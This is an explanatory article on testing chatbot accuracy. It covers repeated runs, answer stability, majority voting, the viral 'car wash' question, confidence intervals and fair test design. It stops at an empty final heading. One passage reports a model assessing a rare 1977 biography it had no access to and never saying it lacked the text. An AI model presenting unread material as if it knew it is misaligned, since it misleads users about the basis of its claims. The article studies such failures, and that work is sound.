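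These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the choice of token only when two candidates are almost tied. Rounding won't reverse the order of two years if the model gives one a probability of 80% and the other 20%, but it might if both are very close to 40%. The variation that remains at temperature zero should therefore be greatest where the model has the least basis for choosing one answer over another.

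One changed token also changes the input for every token after it, so long replies are more likely to differ. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, though many of them may have differed only in wording. A one-line answer contains few tokens, but a reasoning model can write thousands of hidden tokens first, and a near-tie between possible tokens at any point could lead to a different answer.

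Developers can prevent this variation. Thinking Machines Lab released code that keeps calculations in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph, all the outputs matched with this method, which added about 34% overhead. The method makes answers reproducible but not more accurate, and it does not affect search results, routing or memory.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

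Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) describes a test in which its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 70 answers to each question from each chatbot. For the first report, the team marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

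A Turkish news story from the same month, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, appears to cover the same test. It names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports that their answers tended to be incomplete, short on context or poorly sourced.

Consistency was one of five criteria in Full Fact's AI benchmark, along with factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. The project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, defines it as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is worded differently. A chatbot can therefore reword its answer without losing marks for consistency, as long as the content stays the same.

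Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. It also found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The chatbots also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

Some of the other problems had little to do with consistency. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, including policies and figures that had since changed. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. If a chatbot gave a user in Scotland the English rule every day for ten weeks, its answers would be consistent even though they were all wrong.

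Daily testing is close to what users experience because it includes every cause of variation at once, but this also makes it hard to tell which cause was responsible. If an answer changes overnight, the cause could be chance, a new web page or a model update. Asking several times a day would help separate chance from the other two. If answers varied a lot between days but not within them, that would suggest a change in the product or on the web.

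### Right every time or most of the time

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first study in the Wharton School's series on prompting, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times with each prompt. They used the same graduate-level science questions as the series' later study of expert personas. The answers varied even with the temperature set to zero.

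The researchers applied three standards to the 100 answers they collected for each question. The strictest required all 100 to be right. The next required at least 90, which allowed about as many errors as a person might make. The loosest required at least 51, a majority. Most combinations of model and prompt scored barely better than random guessing by the strictest standard.

Comparing these scores with the 25% that random guessing would get on a single attempt at four-option questions makes the models look worse than they were. A score just above 25% here means that a model answered roughly a quarter of the questions correctly 100 times in a row. A program that guessed at random would have practically no chance of doing this on even one question. The models seem to have known some answers well and to have been unreliable on many others.

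The table shows how much the choice of standard matters for a single question, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Chance of a correct answer in one run | Right at least 51 times in 100 | Right at least 90 times in 100 | Right all 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 70% | practically 100% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 58% | 0.003% |
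| 95% | practically 100% | 99% | 0.6% |
| 99% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 37% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 90% |

A question with a 70% chance of a correct answer counts as a success by the majority standard and as a failure by the other two. "Right every time" means little without the number of runs, because a chatbot that is right 99% of the time has a 95% chance of getting five answers in a row right but only a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

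Meincke and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o the same questions, using one prompt that began with "Please" and another that began with "I order you". On individual questions, accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points, sometimes in favor of the polite prompt and sometimes in favor of the command, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. With only one run of each prompt, the researchers could not have distinguished these effects from chance.

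Newer models are still less reliable over repeated runs than their scores on single answers suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November, tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in families of four similar prompts. The top five models got 96–98% of the tasks right on a single try, but their average score was 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right in each of four runs.

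One wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail a family. By this standard, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of the families. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, therefore overstates the problem in concluding that about one easy question in thirteen still causes the model trouble.

The scores also show that errors cluster. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did much better, so most of their errors must have come from a minority of the families.

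This test did not measure recall of dates or names, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. This removed the tasks that models always get right, so the results probably exaggerate how often leading models fail on easy tasks in general.

### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

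An error is unstable if the model gives a wrong answer in some runs and the right one in others, and stable if it gives the same wrong answer every time or nearly every time. Asking again exposes unstable errors but not stable ones.

The table compares the two using Pinhanez and colleagues' results. An answer is stable if the model chose the same option at least nine times in ten. The majority answer is the one the model chose most often.

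| Model and temperature | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Unstable | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 0.3 | 43% | 10% | 47% | 59.0% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 90% | 42.8% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 26% | 48.5% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 82.6% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 82.3% | 83% |
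| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80.5% | 81% |

Llama 3.3 70B gave a stable answer to 98% of the questions at the lower temperature, so someone who asked it the same question ten times would seldom see the answers disagree. However, its stable answer was wrong on 18% of the questions. Almost all of its errors were stable, while most errors by the smaller Llama 3 8B were unstable.

A low temperature can hide a model's uncertainty by making its errors look more stable. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, Qwen's stable errors fell from 15% of the questions to 10%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

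A model can repeat the same error because it learned a false or outdated claim in training. Most of the models in Epstein's medical test gave the same outdated vaccine rule from memory, so a different company's chatbot would usually have made the same mistake. When a model uses search, it can repeat an error because the same misleading page comes up each time. That error may disappear when the page or the search ranking changes, even if the model stays the same.

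### Does agreement mean that the answer is right?

Repeated answers should agree more often when they are right, because a model that is guessing tends to spread its probability over several answers. But if the model has firmly learned a wrong answer, it should repeat that answer consistently too.

In 2024, OpenAI asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found, as expected, that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct. Frequency matched accuracy most closely for o1-preview. An answer it gave in 60 of 100 runs, for example, had about a 60% chance of being right. When the researchers instead asked the models how confident they were, the models consistently overstated their accuracy.

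The experiment grouped answers by matching their text, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers, although they are the same date. This makes some answers look less stable than they were.

More recently, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares a model's two answers to the same question. GPT-5's single answers were right about 53% of the time, but when its two answers agreed, they were right 75% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were about 72% and 87%. A second answer was therefore a useful check, even for leading models, but it failed to catch about a third of each model's wrong answers because the model made a matching mistake both times.

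In Pinhanez and colleagues' test, giving the same answer each time was a much weaker sign of correctness for the larger models. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B was right on 81% of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 59% overall. Llama 3.3 70B was also right on 81% of the questions it answered consistently, but its overall accuracy was 80.5%. If a model answers nearly every question consistently, its consistency can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

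The question format probably explains part of the contrast with GPT-5 and Gemini. A multiple-choice question has only three wrong options, so a model can easily give the same wrong answer twice. If it has to supply a date, there are hundreds of wrong ones, and two wrong guesses will seldom match. Repeated agreement should therefore be stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the question is open than when it is multiple-choice. The Llama and Qwen models are also old, and newer models may behave differently.

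At a higher temperature, a model's repeated answers agree less often, but agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B gave stable answers to only 11% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct.

### Taking the majority answer

Someone with several answers to the same question can choose the most common one. Suppose that a chatbot has a probability p of being right in each run and always gives the same wrong answer when it is not. The chance that the right answer wins a majority of five independent runs is

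p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If p is 70%, the majority is right 84% of the time, and if p is 90%, it is right 99% of the time. But if p is 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time. Voting increases the frequency of whichever answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

Asking a question several times and taking the majority answer can lower accuracy. Imagine a test where the chatbot has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Its first-attempt accuracy is 60%. If it answers each question five times and the majority answer counts, it gets about 99% of the first half right but only about 16% of the second, or about 58% overall.

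When an open question is asked several times and the most common answer is chosen, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives the right year 40% of the time and each of six wrong years 10% of the time, the right year will usually get the most votes. The vote fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

In Pinhanez and colleagues' test, majority voting raised accuracy substantially only where sampling had lowered it a lot. For Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 1.0, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy from 42.8% to 57%. But a single answer from the same model at 0.3 was right 59% of the time, so lowering the temperature worked slightly better than voting. For the two large models, voting changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the researchers counted a tie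 as correct if the right answer was among those tied for first.

Five answers also cost about five times as much as one, and a user has to recognize when different wordings mean the same thing. For a question that matters, the amount of disagreement may be more useful than the most common answer. If five runs produce four different years, a user who accepts the year that came up twice is ignoring a clear warning to look it up.

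## What does one right or wrong answer show about a model?

A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake shows that the chatbot answered one question wrong at least once. People who share it usually want to show that the chatbot is unreliable. To support that claim, the answer must be typical of how the model answers that question, and the question must be typical of others. The screenshot must also come from the version and settings people are arguing about, and it must not have been chosen because the mistake was striking.

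### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two common reactions on social media. Skeptics took the answers as proof that AI isn't very intelligent, while others blamed the question for being unclear.

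Like the riddle about the farmer's sheep, the question tests reasoning, not recall. But people drew conclusions from it just as they do from a wrong date, and several researchers later asked it enough times to check those conclusions.

Opper, a company whose software connects programmers to many companies' models, ran one of the first checks. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had no system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. In a single run, 11 of the 53 models were right. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five models were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time. The table shows six of the 53, with a 95% interval calculated from the ten later runs.

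| Model | First run | Right in ten later runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Right | 10 | 69–100% |
| GPT-5 | Right | 7 | 35–93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Right | 5 | 19–81% |
| Sonar | Right | 0 | 0–31% |
| GLM-4.7 | Wrong | 6 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.2 | Wrong | 0 | 0–31% |

### How much one answer narrows things down

A 95% interval is a range of accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. The method used here excludes an accuracy only if a model with that accuracy would score this low, or this high, less than 2.5% of the time. After one wrong answer, the interval runs from 0 to 97.5%, because a model that is right 97.5% of the time still has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Seven right answers in ten give an interval of about 35% to 93%, and 900 in 1,000 give about 88% to 92%. If all the runs used the same question, the interval applies only to that question. If each run used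 a different question, drawn at random from a larger pool, it applies to the model's accuracy on the pool.

Many testers approximate the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score)/n), where n is the number of answers. This works well for large tests but badly for small ones. After a single wrong answer, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean that the model is never right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods in simulations of small tests, and only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy as often as they should. The Wilson interval for seven right answers out of ten is about 40% to 89%.

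One wrong answer leaves nearly every accuracy possible, but it makes lower ones more plausible. Suppose a model is right on either 60% or 90% of a pool of questions, and it gets one randomly chosen question wrong. The weaker model would do this 40% of the time and the stronger one 10% of the time, so the error is four times as likely to come from the weaker one. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, there is now an 80% chance that the model is the weaker one. If that chance was only 10% beforehand, it rises to about 31%. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model is the weaker one. A right answer is even weaker evidence that it is the stronger one, which is only 1.5 times as likely to give a right answer.

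A right answer can be much stronger evidence that a model has stored a fact when the answer is hard to guess. Random guessing is right half the time when the choice is between "walk" and "drive", but only about once in 365 times for someone's birthday, so a correct birthday is very unlikely to be luck.

When the right answer is easy to guess, it helps to read the reasoning too. The answer from Perplexity's Sonar in its first run was "drive", with the explanation that producing the food a person needs to walk 50 meters causes more pollution than driving that distance. In the ten later runs, the explanation was the same but the answer was "walk".

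In Opper's test, one answer was a better guide to a model's later answers than the intervals suggest. The 11 models that were right the first time were right in 75% of their later runs, while the 42 that were wrong the first time were right in 6% of theirs. Most models, though not Sonar or GLM-4.7, nearly always gave the same answer, so a screenshot from one of them would usually have been typical. But nobody could have known from a single run whether its answer was typical.

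The single run also gave a good estimate of the average across all 53 models, at 21% compared with 20% over the 530 later runs. Some individual models' results were misleading, but chance errors in both directions largely canceled out in the average.

Ten runs are still too few to show that a model is always or never right. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten, and one that is right 10% of the time has the same chance of getting none. Wunderlich concludes that the right answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Jo's experiments show that this is wrong for at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the right answer when the system prompt changed.

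Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the question, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. Wunderlich calls GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, about as reliable as people, but GPT-5's interval is far too wide to support this. GPT-5 also changed its answer between attempts, whereas each person answered only once, so the 71.5% doesn't show how often people would change their answers if asked again.

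### Is the question typical of others?

The car wash question is unusually hard, even among questions that hide a requirement in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 142 such questions for *The Model Says Walk*. In each, something obvious, such as a short distance or a low price, points to one choice, but an unstated requirement rules it out. They asked each of 14 models every question ten times. On average, the models were right 84.2% of the time, but only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. For the other four kinds of requirement, they were right 82–93% of the time.

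Judging models' practical reasoning by the car wash question alone would therefore have been too pessimistic. But models also often failed a similar question. In a second test, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time.

A right answer can mislead in the same way. A model may answer "drive" because it inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving in general. To tell these apart, the researchers also asked about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the car isn't needed. They then built 100 pairs of scenarios that differed by only a few words. In one pair, the first scenario involves a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the second involves a lamp instead.

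In these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice essentially every time the hidden requirement applied. When the requirement no longer applied, it still acted as if it did in 18% of runs. It ranked first of the ten models when only the cases with the requirement counted, but fourth when both halves of each pair counted. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. A test limited to cases where the requirement applied would have missed the first kind of error, and the 2023 test of GPT-4 had a similar flaw because it used only prime numbers.

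### A thousand answers to one question or to a thousand

Any one question may be unusual, so asking more, different questions gives a better measure of a model's accuracy. Repeating the same question helps much less, and the difference can be calculated.

Suppose a tester draws N questions at random from a large pool and asks the model each one K times. As before, p is the chance of a right answer to a given question. The score depends on chance in two ways, because the tester could have drawn other questions and the model could have given other answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

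A single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging K independent runs of the same question divides that by K. The questions also differ from one another, and the variance of p measures how much. Adding the two gives the variance of the average score on one randomly drawn question, and averaging over N questions divides the total by N:

variance of the score = (variance of p between questions + mean of p(1 − p)/K) / N.

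Miller derives a more general version. More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

Suppose a model is certain to answer half the questions in the pool correctly (p = 1) and has a 60% chance on each of the others (p = 0.6). Its true accuracy is 80%. Each p is 0.2 away from that average, so the variance of p is 0.2², or 0.04. The mean of p(1 − p) is half of 0 plus half of 0.24, or 0.12. The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of the accuracy estimate's variance, for four ways of collecting 1,000 answers.

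| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, which is about 4.5 points with 100 questions and 2.5 points with 1,000. If the tester asks one question 1,000 times, the score will be either 100% or close to 60%. The tester will know the chance of a right answer to that question very precisely, but neither score is close to the model's accuracy of 80%.

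With 100 questions, running each one ten times instead of once lowers the standard error from 4.0 points to 2.3. More runs of the same questions can't bring it below 2.0. A tester who treats the ten runs of each question as separate questions will wrongly calculate a standard error of about 1.3 points. Miller warns against pooling answers in this way.

Lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so p becomes 0 or 1 for each question. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance of p across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one run at the normal temperature, but the tester can no longer reduce it by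 repeating the questions.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on what they want to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If the tester only wants to know the accuracy on the test's own questions, only the second term of the formula matters, and repetition can make the result as precise as the tester likes. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all public, so a learner only has to know those questions. A chatbot user usually cares about the wider set. Repetition also helps more when a tester compares two models on the same questions, because some of the differences between questions then cancel out.

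Two tests can have the same average score but differ in how likely a wrong answer is to recur. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models scored about 83%. In the first set, which used simple tables of data, models were fairly consistent each time they answered the same question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. They were less consistent on each question in the second set, which involved judging whether arguments were valid, and their accuracy varied less between questions. A wrong answer in the first set is therefore more likely to recur if the question is repeated.

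### Which version, with which settings?

Even a typical answer to a typical question is evidence about only one version of a model with one set of settings. In Opper's test, GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. If GPT-5.2 had a 70% chance of being right in each run, it would fail all ten only about six times in a million, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Of the nine Claude models, only Claude Opus 4.6 was ever right, and it was right in every run.

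IBM scientist Chris Hay told IBM Think that the models that fail are usually small or have reasoning switched off. Opper's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 answered correctly in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, was right every time. Opper used each company's default settings, so the amount of reasoning may have varied widely between models, and the test can't show how much reasoning matters.

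The system prompt can matter even more, and users rarely see it. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-meter version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered correctly without a system prompt, or with one that only gave it the role of an expert adviser. Adding facts about the user to that role, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the number of correct answers to 6 of 20. When the prompt instead told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it was right 17 times. With all these elements and more background, it was right all 20 times.

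In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when a reasoning instruction was its only instruction. When the same kind of instruction was part of a longer system prompt like those in real products, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one prompt and 6 times out of 20 with another. So a screenshot of one answer could show the same model being right or wrong, depending on the product.

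The way a tester collects answers can also change the result. GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of Opper's ten runs. But when Li and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each option before it wrote anything, it favored the right answer, "drive", for all six wordings. They also found that the model had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

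The date of an answer matters too, because a famous question soon stops being a fair test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that people could no longer reproduce the car wash failure because models had learned the answer from online discussions. A right answer today may therefore come from training data that contained it. Li and colleagues tested July 2026 versions of models on questions that few people had seen, and found that the models still made many errors when an object had to be at the destination.

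### Choosing the striking case

The earlier calculation, in which an error was four times as likely to come from the weaker model, assumed that someone chose one question at random and would have reported the answer whether it was right or wrong. People rarely share screenshots that way, and they may try many questions and post only a mistake. The reader then learns only that at least one answer was wrong, which is almost certain for both models after enough attempts.

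| Questions tried | Chance of an error to post, 60% model | Chance of an error to post, 90% model | How many times likelier from the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | practically 100% | 88% | 1.1 |
| 50 | practically 100% | 99.5% | 1.0 |

An error posted after 50 attempts is no evidence of which model produced it. The same is true when many people try one question each and only the failures spread. If a chatbot gets one easy question in a thousand wrong and people ask it a million of them, they will have about 1,000 mistakes to share.

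If the poster reports the number of attempts, the screenshot becomes useful evidence again, and the same screenshot can then favor the opposite model. Suppose the first nine answers were right and the tenth was wrong. That sequence is almost ten times as likely from a model that is right 90% of the time as from one that is right 60% of the time.

Choosing which answers to show can just as easily make a model look better than it is. A model that is right only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of giving at least one right answer in ten attempts, which a company could use in a demonstration. Someone with all of Opper's results could also have cited only GPT-5.2 to argue that leading models fail the car wash question, or only Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to argue that even small models pass it.

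Researchers sometimes deliberately choose questions that models get wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,145 impossible tasks disguised as ordinary planning problems, such as fueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. They tried each task on a strong model. If it detected the problem too easily, they had another model rewrite the task to hide the problem better, and they kept versions that caused a failure and sounded natural. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time.

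Wu and colleagues say their test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. A comparison with Li and colleagues' 100 pairs suggests how much selection can affect scores. Li and colleagues chose their scenarios by human ratings and fixed each batch before running any model on it. When the hidden requirement applied, Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost 100% of the time and GPT-5.4 92% of the time. On Wu and colleagues' test, the same two models scored 44.5% and 41.2%. Selection isn't the only difference, because one test offered two choices and the other required the model to point out unprompted that the task was impossible.

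### What an anecdote can establish

A single wrong answer can refute a universal claim. If a company says its chatbot never gets a capital city wrong, one genuine error disproves that, however many attempts it took to find. Selecting an example because it is wrong affects what it shows about how often the chatbot errs, but the error still counts against the claim. Likewise, a product that has to be right every time fails that requirement with its first error.

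An anecdote can also reveal a weakness that no benchmark covers. The Mastodon post contained only four answers to one question, but it led Jo, Li, Wu and their colleagues to run controlled experiments, which confirmed a weakness that extends well beyond questions about car washes. Specialists are especially able to find such weaknesses because they can recognize errors that would look plausible to anyone else.

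For another one-question test, the tester bought *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of only 2,000 and apparently no digital edition. The tester then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, at several levels of reasoning effort, to assess Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing ability. Nobody would expect the model to have the passage, so the tester was checking whether it would state that it couldn't read the book. At the highest level tested, it called the description slightly generous and cited school records it had found online. It did not mention at any level that it had no access to the text. When the tester added a request to be humble and avoid unsupported claims, it stated this at only one level.

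The similar answers at different effort levels make it unlikely that this was a single unlucky run. But they all came from one model and one question, which was unusual because it assumed the model could read the book. The tester had first tried questions about Fry's life, but models answered them remarkably well, so the tester moved on to the book's text. The test therefore shows that a leading model can discuss a book it hasn't read as if it had, but not how often it does so. Estimating that would take many such books. The tester kept the details of the passage private to reuse the question on later models without contamination, so others can't check exactly what the model got wrong.

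*The Carwash Test*, a website that recorded 89 runs of a similar question between March and May 2026, defends testing with a single question. It records only first attempts, along with the model and its reasoning setting. It argues that many products use a model's first answer with no chance of correction, and it calls each result "a snapshot in time, not a verdict". It answers the objection that the question is too simple to measure ability by saying that the question tests a narrower skill, keeping track of a task's purpose despite a misleading detail. That defense is reasonable as long as the conclusions are equally narrow. But the site also claims that a model that fails has not demonstrated reasoning, even if it can summarize a legal brief, and one question can't support that claim.

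Repeated failures on one question show how a model handles that question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all ten of Opper's runs and in all 20 of Jo's without a system prompt. If we ignore the small difference in wording, 30 failures out of 30 put its chance of a right answer below about 12%. This is good evidence that the model would nearly always fail when asked this question in this way, but almost no evidence about its accuracy on other questions.

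A single wrong answer also doesn't show why the model failed. In 19 of Jo's 20 runs without a system prompt, the model corrected itself when asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models could often state the relevant common sense when the misleading task was removed. If a model gives a wrong date, repeating the question won't show whether it lacked the fact or failed to recall it.

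## How should a fair test be run, and why do published tests disagree?

A fair test needs many questions, chosen before the tester sees any answers, and a clear rule for what counts as correct. Published tests disagree largely because testers use different rules. Three large audits from 2025 and 2026 reported problems in 14%, 29% and 45% of answers. If only factual errors and outdated information count as problems, the rates are much closer, at about 14%, 12% and 20%.

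### Choosing the questions and writing the key

A tester should first write down the claim being tested. "This chatbot is bad at history" is too vague. A testable version is "The free version of this chatbot, with search on, gives the right year for at least 90% of the treaties in a standard reference list." This names the product and the kind of question, so nobody can later stretch the result to cover medicine or sport. It also sets a pass mark, without which the tester could call a score of 85% a success or a failure, depending on what they had hoped to show.

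The simplest way to choose the questions is to number the entries in the reference list and have a random number generator pick 200. People who make up questions as they chat tend to pursue subjects where the chatbot looks weak and forget the ones it handled easily. The tester should also fix the number of questions in advance, because someone who can stop at any time may stop just after a run of mistakes.

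Each question then needs an answer, a source and the date when the tester checked it. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested chatbots on US voting rules for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that works on extremism and disinformation. They compiled full answers from official election websites before marking any of the chatbots' answers. The date matters because rules change. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary from August 4 to July 21, so a tester using a 2025 answer key in June would have marked the correct date wrong.

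The key should also list acceptable variants and include a rule for marking answers that are right but incomplete. A tester who decides this after reading the answers may be more generous to a favorite chatbot. If an entry in the key is wrong, the tester should correct it for every model and report the change.

### Collecting the answers

The tester should record the product and subscription tier, the model version, the reasoning effort, the tools that were on, the language, the location and the date. Any of these can change the answer, and testers often can't reconstruct them later. If search was available, it also helps to record whether the chatbot used it. In the ISD test, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the models had not searched.

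Every question should be asked in a new conversation with saved memory off, since an earlier question can reveal a later answer. De la Fuente and colleagues had to question Meta's chatbot by hand, so they created new accounts and used a reset command after each prompt, but they still could not rule out that the chatbot had retained information from earlier prompts.

Running each question at least three times, ideally on different days, helps show which errors recur. The tester should average all the runs, not keep only the best one. If time is short, extra questions usually help more than extra runs. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once and advised readers not to treat the differences between models as exact.

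### Marking and publishing

Whoever marks the answers should not know which chatbot gave them. Otherwise, a marker who expects one chatbot to be careless may reject its "around 1994" and accept the same words from another. The tester can copy the answers into a spreadsheet, remove anything that identifies the chatbot and shuffle the rows. Two people should mark the answers separately and settle their disagreements before they find out which chatbot gave which answer.

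A language model can help with the marking, but people should check its work. In the ISD study, a model checked each answer to an ordinary voter question against the answer key and flagged possible errors. Seven analysts then made the decisions, and the team marked a sample of 300 answers again to check how consistent the analysts were.

Finally, the tester should publish the questions, the answer key and all the transcripts, including those with right answers. Readers can then check the marking, and anyone who disagrees with the definition of an error can recount the errors using their own. ISD offers its full data to researchers on request.

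### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. Only A is right on 24 questions, and only B is right on 12. The table uses plausible numbers for the other 164.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 116 | 24 | 140 |
| A wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

A scores 70% and B scores 64%, so A leads by 6 points. To find out how much of this could be luck, give each question a score of 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 if they tied. The average of these scores is 12/200, or 0.06. The average of their squares is 36/200, or 0.18, which makes the variance

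0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764.

The standard error is √(0.1764/200), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, which gives 6 ± 5.8 points, or roughly 0 to 12.

A is probably the better model on questions of this kind, but its true lead could be tiny. A second check uses only the 36 questions where the models differed. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favor A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would happen about 6.5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the result just passes the first check and just fails the second, so it would be unwise to announce a winner without testing more questions.

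The result would be even less certain if the tester had given each model a different set of 200 questions. With the same scores of 70% and 64%, the interval would run from about −3 to 15 points. Pairing helps because

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B,

and the covariance is usually positive, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the tester happens to draw a hard set, both scores fall and the gap changes much less. In this example, the variances are 0.21 and 0.23 and the covariance is 0.13, so pairing removes about 60% of the variance. Without pairing, each model would need about 500 questions for an equally precise result.

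Statisticians have compared paired results in this way for decades. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended doing so for language models and reporting the gap and its standard error alongside the two scores. In later work on evaluation noise, Wang found that, once questions are paired, run-to-run variation usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. If half of the variance in the example came from run-to-run variation, asking each question five times would narrow the margin from 5.8 points to about 4.5. With single runs, narrowing it to 3 points would take about 750 questions.

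Pairing also reduces the effect of a wrong answer key, because both models usually lose the same mark. Pairing can't correct for questions that are unfair to one model, such as those a tester chose because that model had failed them.

The gap between two chatbots' scores needs its own interval, as the ISD results show. On 150 ordinary voter questions in English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The interval for that gap, calculated from these totals alone, is about −2 to 13 points, so GPT-5.5's first place is uncertain. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it requires the results for each question. With either method, GPT-5.5's 25-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

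### Three audits with different error rates

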